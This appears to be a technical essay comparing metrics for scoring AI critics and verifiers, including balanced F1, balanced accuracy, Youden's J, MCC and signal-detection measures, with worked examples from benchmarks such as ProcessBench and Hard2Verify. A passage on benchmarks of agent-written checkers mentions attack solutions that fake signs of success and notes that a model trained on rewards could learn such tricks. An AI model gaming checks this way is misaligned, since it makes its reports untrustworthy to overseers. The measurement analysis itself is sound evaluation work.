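The two averages don't show which rate is which, because both formulas treat the rates symmetrically. A critic that caught 98% of wrong steps and accepted 14% of correct ones would have the same averages as GPT-4.1, but it would raise many false alarms, whereas GPT-4.1 misses most wrong steps. Only the full table published by Pandit and colleagues shows that GPT-4.1's 98% is its correct recall, the share of correct steps it accepts.

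The method also doesn't work on an average of several scores. The overall ProcessBench score, for example, averages four harmonic means, each calculated from a different pair of rates.

### Guessing has no fixed score

A critic that guesses at random can get any balanced F1 from 0 to 50. Suppose it flags a fraction $q$ of all items without looking at them. It then catches a fraction $q$ of the errors and accepts a fraction $1-q$ of the correct items. The two rates add up to 1, so

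$$H = 2q(1-q).$$

| Share of items flagged at random | Error recall | Correct recall | Arithmetic mean | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 25% | 25% | 75% | 50 | 37.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 50 | 18 |
| 1% | 1% | 99% | 50 | 2 |

None of these critics uses any information about the items, so Youden's J is zero for all of them. Yet balanced F1 is far higher for the coin flip than for the critic that flags one item in a hundred.

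This matters because many real critics score below 50. GPT-4.1 scored 24.66, about half of what a coin flip would get, although it clearly can tell wrong steps from correct ones to some extent. It caught about 110 errors and raised only 19 false alarms, so about 85% of its flags were right. Flags assigned by coin flip would be right 42% of the time, which is the error share.

The same thing happens to other critics in the study. On single steps, 12 of the 29 have a balanced F1 below 50, but nine of those 12 have an arithmetic mean above 50, so they do better than chance. Pandit and colleagues treat 50 as the score for random guessing on both means. A coin flip does score 50 on both, but a reader who compares these nine critics' balanced F1 with that score would wrongly conclude that they are worse than guessing.

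A fairer comparison is with a guesser that flags steps at random, but as often as the critic does. GPT-4.1 flagged about 7% of all steps. A random critic flagging at that rate would have a balanced F1 of about 13, and GPT-4.1 scored nearly twice that.

A score of 50 is an even less suitable baseline for chance when a critic has to find the first error, because a guesser would also need to pick the right step. A critic that flipped a coin to decide whether a solution had an error, and if so picked one of nine steps at random, would score about 10. By that standard, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's score of 37.3 is well above chance, although Pandit and colleagues describe it as significantly below chance.

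### The exchange rate between errors and false alarms

Any average of two rates implies an exchange rate, meaning how many points of correct recall a critic can give up for one more point of error recall without changing its score. For the arithmetic mean it is always one to one. For balanced F1, differentiating the formula gives

$$\left(\frac{\text{correct recall}}{\text{error recall}}\right)^2.$$

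So the exchange rate depends on the critic's own two rates, not on how harmful a miss or a false alarm would be to its users. When Llama-3.3-70B judged OlympiadBench solutions, its correct recall was about three times its error recall, so one point of error recall was worth about nine points of correct recall in the harmonic mean.

Llama-3.3-70B and its predecessor, Llama-3.1-70B, have the same balanced F1 on OlympiadBench, 46.7. The older model located about 27 more errors but rejected about 82 more correct solutions. Some users would gladly accept that trade and others wouldn't, but balanced F1 ranks the two models equally.

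A close result from 2026 turns on this exchange rate. Lee and colleagues compare their best method, called CPMI_Merge, with an older and more expensive one called PAV. These are the averages of the published rates over the four ProcessBench subsets:

| Training method | Error recall | Correct recall | Published balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPMI_Merge | 26.7% | 59.5% | 36.8 |
| PAV | 25.0% | 71.0% | 36.6 |

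CPMI_Merge's harmonic mean is 0.2 points higher. It located 1.7 percentage points more errors but accepted 11.5 points fewer correct solutions. The new method takes much less compute, which may be reason enough to use it, but the table doesn't show that it produces a better critic.

Balanced F1 can also be very noisy when the lower rate is measured on few items. When one rate is close to zero, a one-point change in it moves balanced F1 by almost two points, but the arithmetic mean by only half a point. The percentages published for Skywork-PRM-1.5B on whole Hard2Verify solutions are consistent with a test containing only 17 correct solutions, of which the model accepted two. If it had accepted one more, its balanced F1 would have risen from 20.9 to 29.7, and its arithmetic mean from 52.5 to 55.4.

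When the lower rate is close to zero, the higher rate has almost no influence, since balanced F1 can never be more than twice the lower rate. Zheng and colleagues normally took a majority vote over eight answers from each open model. When they used a single answer from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B instead, its correct recall on OlympiadBench dropped from 99.1% to 13.3%, but its balanced F1 fell only from 4.1 to 0.0.

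### Tuning the threshold on the score

Many evaluators choose the process reward model threshold that gives the highest balanced F1, which means they use a test set's labels to tune the critic.

How much tuning the threshold helps depends on the labels used to tune it. For the two Skywork models, Zheng and colleagues picked the threshold that worked best on GSM8K and kept it for the other three subsets. They then repeated the test with the best threshold for each subset to get an upper bound on the models' scores.

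| Skywork-PRM-7B on OlympiadBench | Error recall | Correct recall | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold chosen on GSM8K | 17.9% | 31.9% | 22.9 |
| Threshold chosen on OlympiadBench | 18.9% | 48.1% | 27.1 |

Both rows show the same model. Both rates improved, probably because a more lenient threshold also stopped the model from flagging a step before the real error, which ProcessBench counts as a miss. The gain of 4.2 points is enough to change the model's rank relative to Math-Shepherd, another process reward model, which scored 24.8 on this subset. On MATH, the same adjustment added less than a point.

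Later papers differ in the data they tune on. Nikulkov uses GSM8K, as in the original procedure, but chooses the method for turning scores into verdicts as well as the threshold. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the MATH subset for critics that produce a numerical score. Pandit and colleagues set thresholds on 100 of Hard2Verify's 200 solutions, and found that the results of process reward models can vary considerably with the threshold.

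Lee and colleagues use the best threshold for each dataset they test on. This is fair to the methods they trained themselves, if they treated them all the same way. But they also list scores from earlier work for Math-Shepherd and another model, RLHFlow, and those scores match or nearly match the ones Zheng and colleagues obtained without tuning the threshold this way. Part of the new critic's lead over these two models could therefore come from the tuning.

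Xu and colleagues gave the advantage to the rival critics instead. They tried about 200 thresholds for each of seven rivals and reported the best one per dataset, while their own model gave yes-or-no verdicts and had no threshold to tune. With GPT-5-mini supplying the step labels, their model still averaged 67.4, against 65.9 for the strongest rival. The rivals' advantage makes that result more convincing.

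It is safer to set the threshold on separate data that resembles the intended use and then keep it fixed. Even then, balanced F1 may be the wrong target, because it tends to favor thresholds that give similar rates on both classes. A team that can tolerate few false alarms would want a different threshold.

### Why penalize a lopsided critic at all

A heavy penalty makes practical sense because a critic that accepts or rejects almost everything gives its user very little information. About 39% of the Hard2Verify steps that GPT-4.1 accepted were wrong, barely less than the 42% among all steps. For GPT-5, about 14% of accepted steps were wrong.

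The arithmetic mean makes GPT-4.1's weakness less obvious. Its mean of 56.2 might look mediocre but usable next to GPT-5's 86.5, while its balanced F1 of 24.7, next to GPT-5's 85.8, clearly shows a serious problem. Balanced F1 is probably more helpful for anyone choosing a critic to approve work without further review.

The practical argument justifies placing GPT-4.1 far below GPT-5, but not below a coin flip, which is useful to nobody. GPT-4.1's flags were right about 85% of the time, not far below GPT-5's 91%, so it could still be useful to someone who only wants a short list of likely errors.

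The other limit is that a critic's two rates may be adjustable. If the critic produces numerical scores, its user can often fix an imbalance between the rates by moving the threshold. Prompted critics can be adjusted too. In *AdvancedMathBench*, requiring eight favorable verdicts instead of one made the critic stricter without retraining. A low balanced F1 may therefore reflect a poor setting more than a poor ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

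## The arithmetic mean of the two rates

Balanced accuracy, the arithmetic mean of the two rates, ranks critics exactly as Youden's J does because it is only a rescaled version of it:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{error recall} + \text{correct recall}}{2} = \frac{J+1}{2}.$$

Collot and colleagues base their theory on J but recommend reporting balanced accuracy, because readers are used to scores between 0 and 1 and common software already computes it. Their argument is specifically about choosing a critic to compare AI models with each other.

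### How much of a real difference survives

Suppose a developer wants to know which of several models breaks a safety rule most often. The developer has a critic label responses from each model and compares the shares it flags. To choose the critic, the developer tests candidates on a separate "golden set" of responses whose true labels are known. Golden sets are usually unbalanced because violations are rare and labels are expensive. Collot and colleagues therefore want a score that doesn't change with the share of violations in the set, doesn't depend on which class is called positive, and counts mistakes on both classes.

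Let $x$ be the share of a model's responses that really are violations. The critic flags some of these correctly and also flags some harmless responses, so the share it flags is

$$y = \text{error recall} \times x + (1-\text{correct recall})(1-x) = (1-\text{correct recall}) + J x.$$

This is a straight line. It starts at the false alarm rate, which is what the critic would report for a model with no violations, and its slope is J. When the developer subtracts one model's result from another's, the false alarm rate cancels:

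$$\Delta y = J \times \Delta x.$$

So J is the fraction of a real difference between two models that appears in the critic's flag rates. With an error recall of 76% and a correct recall of 85%, J is 0.61. If two models break the rule in 5% and 15% of their responses, this critic will flag about 18% and 24%, so the ten-point difference shrinks to six. A critic with a J of zero would flag the same share of every model's responses, and one with a negative J would reverse the models' order.

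J is only the slope, though, and a critic with a high J can still be far off about any single model. The model with 5% violations looks as if it had 18%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the flagged share is an unbiased estimate of the true share only if the critic is perfect. (Misses and false alarms can also happen to cancel, which for this critic occurs at a true share of about 38%.)

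Anyone who knows the two rates can undo the distortion by solving the equation for $x$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$x = \frac{y - (1-\text{correct recall})}{J}.$$

This correction converts the flagged shares of 18% and 24% back into violation rates of 5% and 15%. But dividing by J also magnifies random error, here by a factor of 1.6. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the line in the other direction, to adjust a safety limit instead of a measurement. If the developer allows violations in at most 5% of responses, the limit for the share this critic flags should be about 18%.

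### The simulation

Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 scenarios to test how well different scores work for choosing critics. Each scenario had five models with random violation rates between 1% and 50%. It also had three critics, each with an error recall and a false alarm rate drawn independently between 0 and 100%. Every critic labeled responses from all five models, and the best critic was the one whose labels put the most pairs of models in the right order. The researchers then used each score to choose a critic, based only on a simulated golden set.

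| Score used to choose | Picked the best critic | Average loss in correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Mean of the F1 scores for the two classes | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| Ordinary F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Balanced accuracy had the smallest loss whether violations were common or rare in the golden set. Accuracy's loss more than doubled between golden sets with 30% to 70% violations and those with 0.5% to 5%. Collecting more golden labels helped every score, but the benefit mostly levelled off after one or two thousand labels. Ordinary F1 did worst in the main results, but accuracy did worst when the researchers varied the number of responses per model. It's unclear which settings produced the main results, because the paper's body gives 200 responses per model and 800 golden labels, while its appendix gives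 2,000 of each.

The simulation's biggest limitation is its choice of critics. It drew error recall and false alarm rate independently, so half of its critics had a negative J, and in one scenario out of eight all three did. A developer would normally discard such critics or reverse their verdicts. Some of the advantage of balanced accuracy probably comes from avoiding them, since ordinary F1 can rank a bad critic that flags nearly everything above a better one. If a quarter of responses are violations, a critic that flags 95% of the violations and 98% of the harmless responses has an F1 of 39. One that flags 30% and 12% has an F1 of 36, although only this second critic flags violations more often than harmless responses. The simulation doesn't show how much the choice of score matters when every critic beats guessing. It also gives each critic the same two rates on every model.

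### A choice between two real critics

Collot and colleagues also compare two critics on a golden set of 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Error recall | 76% | 57% |
| Correct recall | 85% | 92% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81 | 75 |
| Balanced F1 | 80 | 70 |
| Ordinary F1 | 45 | 47 |
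| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |

They conclude that balanced accuracy correctly ranks A as the better critic, while accuracy and ordinary F1 would have ranked the wrong one higher. Balanced F1 also ranks A higher, by an even larger margin.

A is the better critic for catching violations only if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, because it catches 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer would do better to accept every response than to use either critic. Accepting everything gives 83 wrong verdicts, compared with 105 for B and 153 for A.

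The golden set is also too small to distinguish the two critics with confidence. Error recall is measured on only 83 violations, so critic A's has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Catching one more violation would raise balanced accuracy by 0.6 points, while one fewer false alarm would raise it by only 0.05. Balanced accuracy becomes noisier as violations become rarer, though it doesn't change systematically.

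### The costs that balanced accuracy implies

The same reasoning works for any pair of critics. Let $M$ be the cost of a miss and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. The average cost per item is

$$s(1-\text{error recall})M + (1-s)(1-\text{correct recall})F,$$

where $s$ is the error share. One extra point of error recall saves an amount proportional to $sM$, and one extra point of correct recall saves an amount proportional to $(1-s)F$. Balanced accuracy treats the two points as equally valuable, which is right only if $sM = (1-s)F$, or

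$$\frac{M}{F} = \frac{1-s}{s}.$$

So the rarer errors are, the more weight balanced accuracy implicitly gives to each miss.

| Set | Error share | Cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A set with very rare errors | 1% | 99 |
| Collot and colleagues' golden set | 8.3% | 11 |
| Steps in PRMBench | 16% | about 5 |
| Steps in Hard2Verify | 42% | 1.4 |
| A set with equal numbers | 50% | 1 |
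| Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench | 76% | 0.3 |

In balanced accuracy on the golden set, a miss counts as much as 11 false alarms. A developer who considers a miss as bad as six false alarms would still prefer critic A, but one who considers it as bad as three would prefer critic B. The choice depends on the share of responses that are violations in actual use. If that share were only 1% and both critics kept their rates, A would be the better choice only if a miss were worse than about 36 false alarms, though its balanced accuracy would still be 81.

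Smits (2010) derived this ratio for medical tests in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*. Smits showed that Youden's index weights the two mistakes equally only when exactly half of the people are ill, although Youden had written that it treats them as equally undesirable and doesn't depend on how many people are ill. At a prevalence of 25%, one missed patient counts as heavily as three healthy people wrongly diagnosed, and at 75% the ratio is reversed.

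This matters when a clinic uses J to set a threshold. In an invented example with 120 people, J gives the same threshold at 25% and 75% prevalence, because sensitivity and specificity are the same at both. If a missed case and a false alarm count as equally bad, the index Smits uses gives a higher threshold at 25% than at 75%. Smits finds it hard to imagine that an oncologist would value a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men.

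Smits accepts that J's weighting can sometimes make sense. When a disease is rare, a positive screening test may only send someone to a doctor, so a false alarm does little harm compared with a miss. When the disease is common, a positive result may lead to invasive treatment, so a false alarm can do more harm. Smits objects to using J by default, without checking whether its weights fit the case.

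Collot and colleagues can reply that they are choosing a critic only to compare models, not to catch individual violations, so nobody acts on a single flag and the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm doesn't matter. They also say that a critic with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision or more false alarms, that a safety team may need very high error recall, and that evaluators should also look at the separate rates. Given those limits, the objection that misses and false alarms can differ in harm doesn't refute their argument, but it does rule out using balanced accuracy as a general measure of a critic's quality.

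### Noise and the slope

The argument from the slope is incomplete even for comparing models. If a developer could collect unlimited responses, any critic with a positive J would put the models in the right order, however flat the line. J matters because real samples are finite and a small difference can disappear in the noise. But the noise also depends on the critic. For $n$ independent responses from each of two models with similar violation rates, the standard error of the measured difference is about

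$$\sqrt{\frac{2y(1-y)}{n}},$$

where $y$ is the share of responses the critic flags. When $y$ is below 50%, a critic that flags less often also produces less noise. What counts is therefore J divided by $\sqrt{y(1-y)}$.

Up to a factor that depends only on the error share, this is the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which measures the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, give the relation as

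$$\text{MCC} = J \times \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{y(1-y)}}.$$

The number of responses a developer needs to detect a given small difference is proportional to $1/\text{MCC}^2$. Applied to the pair of critics above, and to another pair that Collot and colleagues compare on a set with 20% violations, the formula gives:

| | J | Share flagged | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% violations, critic A | 0.61 | 19.6% | 0.427 |
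| 8.3% violations, critic B | 0.49 | 11.6% | 0.423 |
| 20% violations, higher-J critic | 0.225 | 7.0% | 0.353 |
| 20% violations, lower-J critic | 0.20 | 4.0% | 0.408 |

Critics A and B are almost equally good at telling apart models whose violation rates are near 8.3%. A's steeper slope helps little because A also raises many more false alarms. If the models' rates were below about 7%, B would be slightly better.

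In the other pair, the order reverses. The first critic, which has the lower J, catches 20% of violations and flags no harmless responses. The second catches 25% of violations and flags 2.5% of harmless responses. Collot and colleagues call the second critic better, but for models with violation rates near 20%, it would need about a third more responses to detect the same difference. With 1,000 responses each from two models whose true rates are 15% and 25%, the second critic would put the models in the wrong order roughly 2% of the time, compared with 1% for the first, which balanced accuracy ranks lower.

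This is consistent with the simulation. Its critics had values of J from −1 to 1, so differences in slope usually outweighed differences in noise. In the two worked cases, J differs by only 0.12 and 0.025, so differences in noise can determine which critic is better. Developers choosing between good critics probably face small differences like these more often than large ones.

Chicco and colleagues favor MCC for another reason. It is high only if a classifier does well on both classes and both of its verdicts are usually right. They consider a classifier with rates of 99% and 95% on a set where the positive class is very rare. Its J is 0.94 on any set, but if 1% of items were positive, its MCC would be about 0.40, because most of its flags would be wrong. However, MCC depends on the error share, and Chicco and colleagues advise that it may be best to ignore such scores when a test set's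 mix is arbitrary. A developer who wants to use MCC to choose a critic should calculate it from the critic's two rates at the violation rates they expect among the models.

Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, is another alternative. Collot and colleagues reject it because it treats the true labels as another rater's opinion and can fall towards zero when one class is rare. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites them but still uses kappa as its main measure for 21 critics and about 541,000 verdicts. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the critics in *Reliability without Validity* choose the better of two responses, and Collot and colleagues limit their argument to critics that judge one response at a time. Kappa also equals J when the classes are equally common. On RewardBench, a set where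 the better response was equally likely to come first or second, Kimi K2.5 agreed with the labels 93.7% of the time. That implies a J of 0.874, and its published kappa is 0.873.

### Where the two means disagree

The choice between the two means matters most for critics with very uneven rates. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports both means and both rates for several such critics.

SPC stands for "self-play critic". Chen and colleagues trained one copy of a small language model to turn correct steps of mathematics solutions into subtly wrong ones, and another copy to catch the errors. To check that an altered step was wrong, they had a solver continue from it several times. They kept the altered step only if the solver never reached the right answer from it but did so at least 75% of the time from the original. The critic earned a reward for catching an altered step, and the model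 that wrote the step earned one when the critic missed it.

They tested critics on equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, so the arithmetic mean is the same as accuracy. DeltaBench, one of the test sets, contains long solutions by reasoning models. These are some of the results, for models that are now old:

| Critic, on DeltaBench | Error recall | Correct recall | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
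|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPC after two rounds | 52.8% | 68.2% | 60.5 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 26.8% | 90.1% | 58.5 | 41.3 |
| Math-Shepherd | 98.8% | 7.69% | 53.3 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.9% | 54.9% | 50.9 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 42.0% | 49.9 | 48.7 |

Both means rank SPC first. After that, the arithmetic mean ranks the two process reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, above the two prompted models, and the harmonic mean ranks them below. But neither prompted model did detectably better than a coin flip. Half of the steps GPT-4o accepted were correct, the same share as in the whole set. Math-Shepherd accepted very few steps, but about 87% of those were correct. GPT-4.1 did the reverse on Hard2Verify, where it flagged few steps and was usually right when it did.

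The arithmetic mean is a better guide than the harmonic mean to whether these critics' verdicts carry any information. It also shows when a critic is worse than guessing, which the harmonic mean can't. Five of the six prompted models scored below 50, the score expected from guessing, and Llama-3.1-70B, at 44.6, would have done better with its verdicts reversed. But the arithmetic mean of 53.3 for Math-Shepherd makes it hard to see that the model is unusable for approving steps at this threshold, where it rejected 92% of the correct ones.

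The means also disagree about whether SPC's training was working. These are its results on PRM800K, a set of steps labeled by people:

| SPC, on PRM800K | Error recall | Correct recall | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 74.2% | 67.8% | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| After one round | 86.1% | 59.4% | 72.8 | 70.3 |
| After two rounds | 76.9% | 74.8% | 75.8 | 75.8 |

One round of self-play training raised error recall by 12 points and lowered correct recall by 8. The arithmetic mean rose and the harmonic mean fell slightly. Both means changed little for a test with 1,341 steps of each kind, so the table mostly shows that the critic had become more likely to call a step wrong. On this evenly mixed set, the version after one round is better than the original if a miss is more than about 0.7 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 10% of steps were wrong, a miss would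 have to be more than about six times as bad. After the second round, both rates were higher than before self-play, so that version is better than the original however the two kinds of mistake are weighted.

### A rescaled score for checkers that can fail to answer

Yin and colleagues use J, multiplied by 100, as the main score in their 2026 benchmark of checkers written by AI agents. A perfect checker scores 100, and one that always gives the same verdict scores 0, instead of the 50 it would get on ordinary balanced accuracy.

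The checkers are programs, so they can crash, run out of time or return something that isn't a verdict. Yin and colleagues count such a case as neither a correct acceptance nor a caught error, but keep it in the total. A checker that never returned a valid verdict would have both rates at zero and score −100. A score below zero can therefore come from failed runs rather than from verdicts that are worse than guessing. This may be why one model scored −25.9 on the coding tasks.

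Both rates are calculated for each task and then averaged over the 222 tasks, so a task with many test cases doesn't count for more than one with few. The average can hide a sharp split between tasks where the checker works well and tasks where it fails completely. In a separate batch of checkers written by GPT-6-astra, about a third rejected every solution to their task, which gives a score of 0 for that task. GPT-6-astra scored 62.1 in the main comparison. If a similar share of those checkers rejected every solution, the rest would average about 90, and most of the room for improvement would be in the tasks where the checker failed completely.

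Models with the same score can also have very different faults:

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Deliberate attacks accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% | 52.9 |

The attacks are invalid solutions built to exploit gaps in the checking, for example by faking signs of success. Someone who uses the checkers to train a model with rewards might well prefer GPT-5.6-sol, because the model being trained could learn any trick that earns a reward. Someone who can't lose many valid solutions might prefer Kimi K3. Balanced F1 would put Kimi K3 ahead, 76 to 71, but only because its two rates are closer together.

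An experiment with reasoning effort shows that the score can rise even when the number of wrong verdicts increases. On tasks that involve calling software tools, more effort led GPT-6-astra's checkers to accept 63 more valid solutions. They also accepted 128 invalid solutions that they had rejected at lower effort, and rejected only three that they had wrongly accepted. The score rose by 3.9 points despite the 62 additional wrong verdicts, because the test set has three times as many invalid solutions as valid ones for these tasks, so each valid solution counts for more.

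### Balancing on what the rater already knew

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) extends the arithmetic mean to the question of whether a model's explanation of its answer helps a reader judge if the answer is correct. Balanced accuracy alone can't settle this, since a reader may judge well after seeing the explanation only because the answer was easy to check without it.

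They therefore have a rater judge each answer twice, once without the explanation and once with it. They sort the answers into four groups, by whether the answer was correct and whether the rater's judgment without the explanation was right. In each group they measure how often the judgment with the explanation is right. Balanced verifiability is the plain average of these four shares.

A rater that accepts everything after reading the explanation scores 0.5, because it is right about all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. A rater that ignores the explanation and never changes a judgment also scores 0.5, because it stays right in the two groups where it was right before and wrong in the other two. Good initial judgments would raise that rater's balanced accuracy but not its balanced verifiability.

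A small study with 19 students suggests that the earlier judgment matters because explanations helped most when the rater couldn't already check the answer. The students judged 83.6% of mathematics answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them. For AI raters that had to answer without reasoning, explanations raised the figure from 55.0% to 84.8%.

In the main experiments, three AI raters judged answers from seven models. Two of the models gave these results on grade-school mathematics problems:

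| | OLMo2-7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 75.4% | 95.9% |
| Wrong answer, rater wrong before | 0.469 | 0.073 |
| Wrong answer, rater right before | 0.723 | 0.263 |
| Correct answer, rater wrong before | 0.886 | 0.950 |
| Correct answer, rater right before | 0.962 | 0.991 |
| Balanced verifiability | 0.760 | 0.569 |

DeepSeek-V3 answered far more questions correctly, but its explanations were much worse at exposing its mistakes. When a rater had correctly rejected a wrong answer, reading the explanation led it to accept that answer about three times out of four. Rewriting explanations in a clearer style didn't reliably help. On mathematics problems, versions that included disagreements with the model's other attempts raised balanced verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08.

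Equal weighting also makes DeepSeek-V3's score of 0.569 much less certain than OLMo2-7B's. The researchers sampled only 200 questions per benchmark, and about 4% of DeepSeek-V3's answers were wrong, so the two wrong-answer groups make up half of its score but contain the answers to only a handful of questions. The score depends on the rater too, because a stronger rater would sort the same answers into different groups.

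## Reporting the two rates separately

An average can give the same score to two critics that suit different jobs. Suppose one critic has an error recall of 95% and a correct recall of 60%, and another has these rates reversed. Each judges 1,000 solutions, half of them correct.

| | First critic | Second critic |
|---|---|---|
| Error recall | 95% | 60% |
| Correct recall | 60% | 95% |
| Arithmetic mean | 77.5 | 77.5 |
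| Balanced F1 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| Solutions accepted | 325 | 675 |
| Share of accepted solutions that are correct | 92% | 70% |
| Correct solutions thrown away | 200 (40%) | 25 (5%) |

Neither mean can tell these critics apart. On this evenly mixed set, accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient can't either.

A team that uses accepted solutions without checking them again would probably prefer the first critic. About 8% of the solutions it accepts are wrong, compared with 30% for the second. The first critic also rejects two out of five correct solutions, but that hardly matters if a model can easily write more. To get 300 correct solutions with the first critic, the team would need 1,000 attempts and would also accept 25 wrong solutions. With the second, it would need about 630 attempts and would accept about 126 wrong ones. The second critic makes more sense where correct solutions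 are scarce and someone checks the accepted ones anyway.

### Separating ability from threshold

The first critic may be no better than the second at telling wrong solutions from correct ones, and may just flag solutions more readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people perceive faint signals, measures this ability separately from the tendency to flag.

The theory assumes that a critic arrives at some level of suspicion about every item, and flags the item if that level passes a threshold. Some correct items look more suspicious than others, so their levels spread out around an average. The levels of erroneous items spread out around a higher average. Because the two groups overlap, the critic makes some mistakes wherever the threshold is. Two numbers describe its position:

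- **d′** (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. It is zero for a critic that can't tell the groups apart.
- **c**, the criterion, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means that the critic flags readily, and a positive c that it flags reluctantly.

Nobody needs to observe the levels of suspicion to estimate these numbers. If both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the two rates are enough. Let $z(p)$ be the point on a standard normal curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.95) = 1.645$. The estimates, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses to study when language models decide to act, are then

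$$d' = z(\text{error recall}) - z(\text{false alarm rate}),$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{error recall}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\right].$$

For the first critic above, 95% of erroneous items lie above the threshold, so the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations below their average. It is also 0.253 standard deviations above the average for correct items, because 40% of those lie above it. The distance between the two averages, d′, is 1.645 + 0.253 = 1.90. The midpoint between them is 0.95 above the average for correct items, and the threshold is 0.70 below that midpoint, so c is −0.70. For the second critic, d′ is also 1.90, but c is +0.70. Under these assumptions, the two could be the same critic with different thresholds.

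Moving that threshold to the midpoint would give the critic about 83% on both rates. Its arithmetic mean would rise by 5 points and its balanced F1 by 9, although it would be no better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. A third critic with both rates at 77.5% has the same arithmetic mean as the first two and a balanced F1 four points higher, even though its d′ is only 1.51.

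As *Beyond Accuracy* points out, the remedies also differ, since a critic with a low d′ needs a more capable model, while one with a badly placed criterion only needs recalibration.

But the assumption of equal spread may well be wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested it on three small language models answering factual questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. In all 42 combinations of model, question set and sampling temperature, the evidence was more spread out for correct answers than for wrong ones. The spread for wrong answers was mostly between 0.5 and 0.85 times the spread for correct ones, a ratio estimated from the slope of a fitted line.

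These models weren't checking anyone else's work, so the ratio could be different for critics, but its size matters a great deal. Suppose the first critic's threshold were raised until it flagged only 5% of correct solutions. With equal spreads, it would then catch 60% of errors, like its mirror image. It would catch only 25% if the spread for errors were 0.6 times the spread for correct solutions, and 79% if the spread for correct solutions were 0.6 times the spread for errors. In both of these unequal cases, the formulas above would give a different d′ than before, even though only the threshold had changed. A small change in d′ is therefore weak evidence that a critic's ability has changed, unless the evaluator has measured the rates at several thresholds.

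Some settings that appear to adjust only the threshold have other effects. Cacioli expected sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to shift only the threshold. Raising it did shift the threshold, but it also changed how well the evidence separated right answers from wrong ones, partly because the models gave different answers.

### Thresholds that shift by accident

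A critic's threshold can move without anyone intending it. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, studied a common arrangement in which the same model checks work and then repairs it. They examined whether having just done both changes how a model judges the next piece of work.

The researchers asked models to judge solutions from ProcessBench. In some runs, the model's context already contained a finished exchange in which it had audited a different solution and then handled a repair request. The new request was identical, character for character, to the one used in runs with no earlier exchange. Control runs contained an unrelated exchange of about the same length. The researchers tested three open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Ministral-3-14B, with five wordings of the audit instruction. Each model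 judged each solution eight times, because a single verdict might not reveal a shift of a few points in how readily the model objects.

The earlier audit and repair lowered the false alarm rate in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the unrelated exchange. To test whether the models had become more discerning or only more lenient, Mazaheri and Mazaheri also ran them on 929 solutions that contain errors. They counted an error as caught if the model judged the solution incorrect, regardless of where it located the error. The table compares the models with and without the earlier exchange for the main wording, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

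| Model | Error recall | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.8% → 90.5% | 18.5% → 15.7% | 2.23 → 2.32 | −0.22 → −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.1% → 88.5% | 23.2% → 19.7% | 2.02 → 2.05 | −0.28 → −0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 96.9% → 95.7% | 69.1% → 62.6% | 1.37 → 1.40 | −1.18 → −1.02 |

The criterion moved toward flagging less in all 15 combinations, and in 13 of them the shift remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No combination had a significant gain in d′.

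This doesn't prove that the models' ability stayed the same, because the test for d′ is less sensitive. Sampling noise in the two rates affects d′ twice as much as c, so a change in d′ has to be twice as large to be detectable. The estimated change in d′ was positive in 13 of the 15 combinations, and for Qwen3.6-27B in the table it was larger than the change in c. When the two Qwen models were allowed to reason before answering, the criterion shifted again while the estimated change in d′ was almost exactly zero. That makes a pure threshold shift more likely, at least for those two models.

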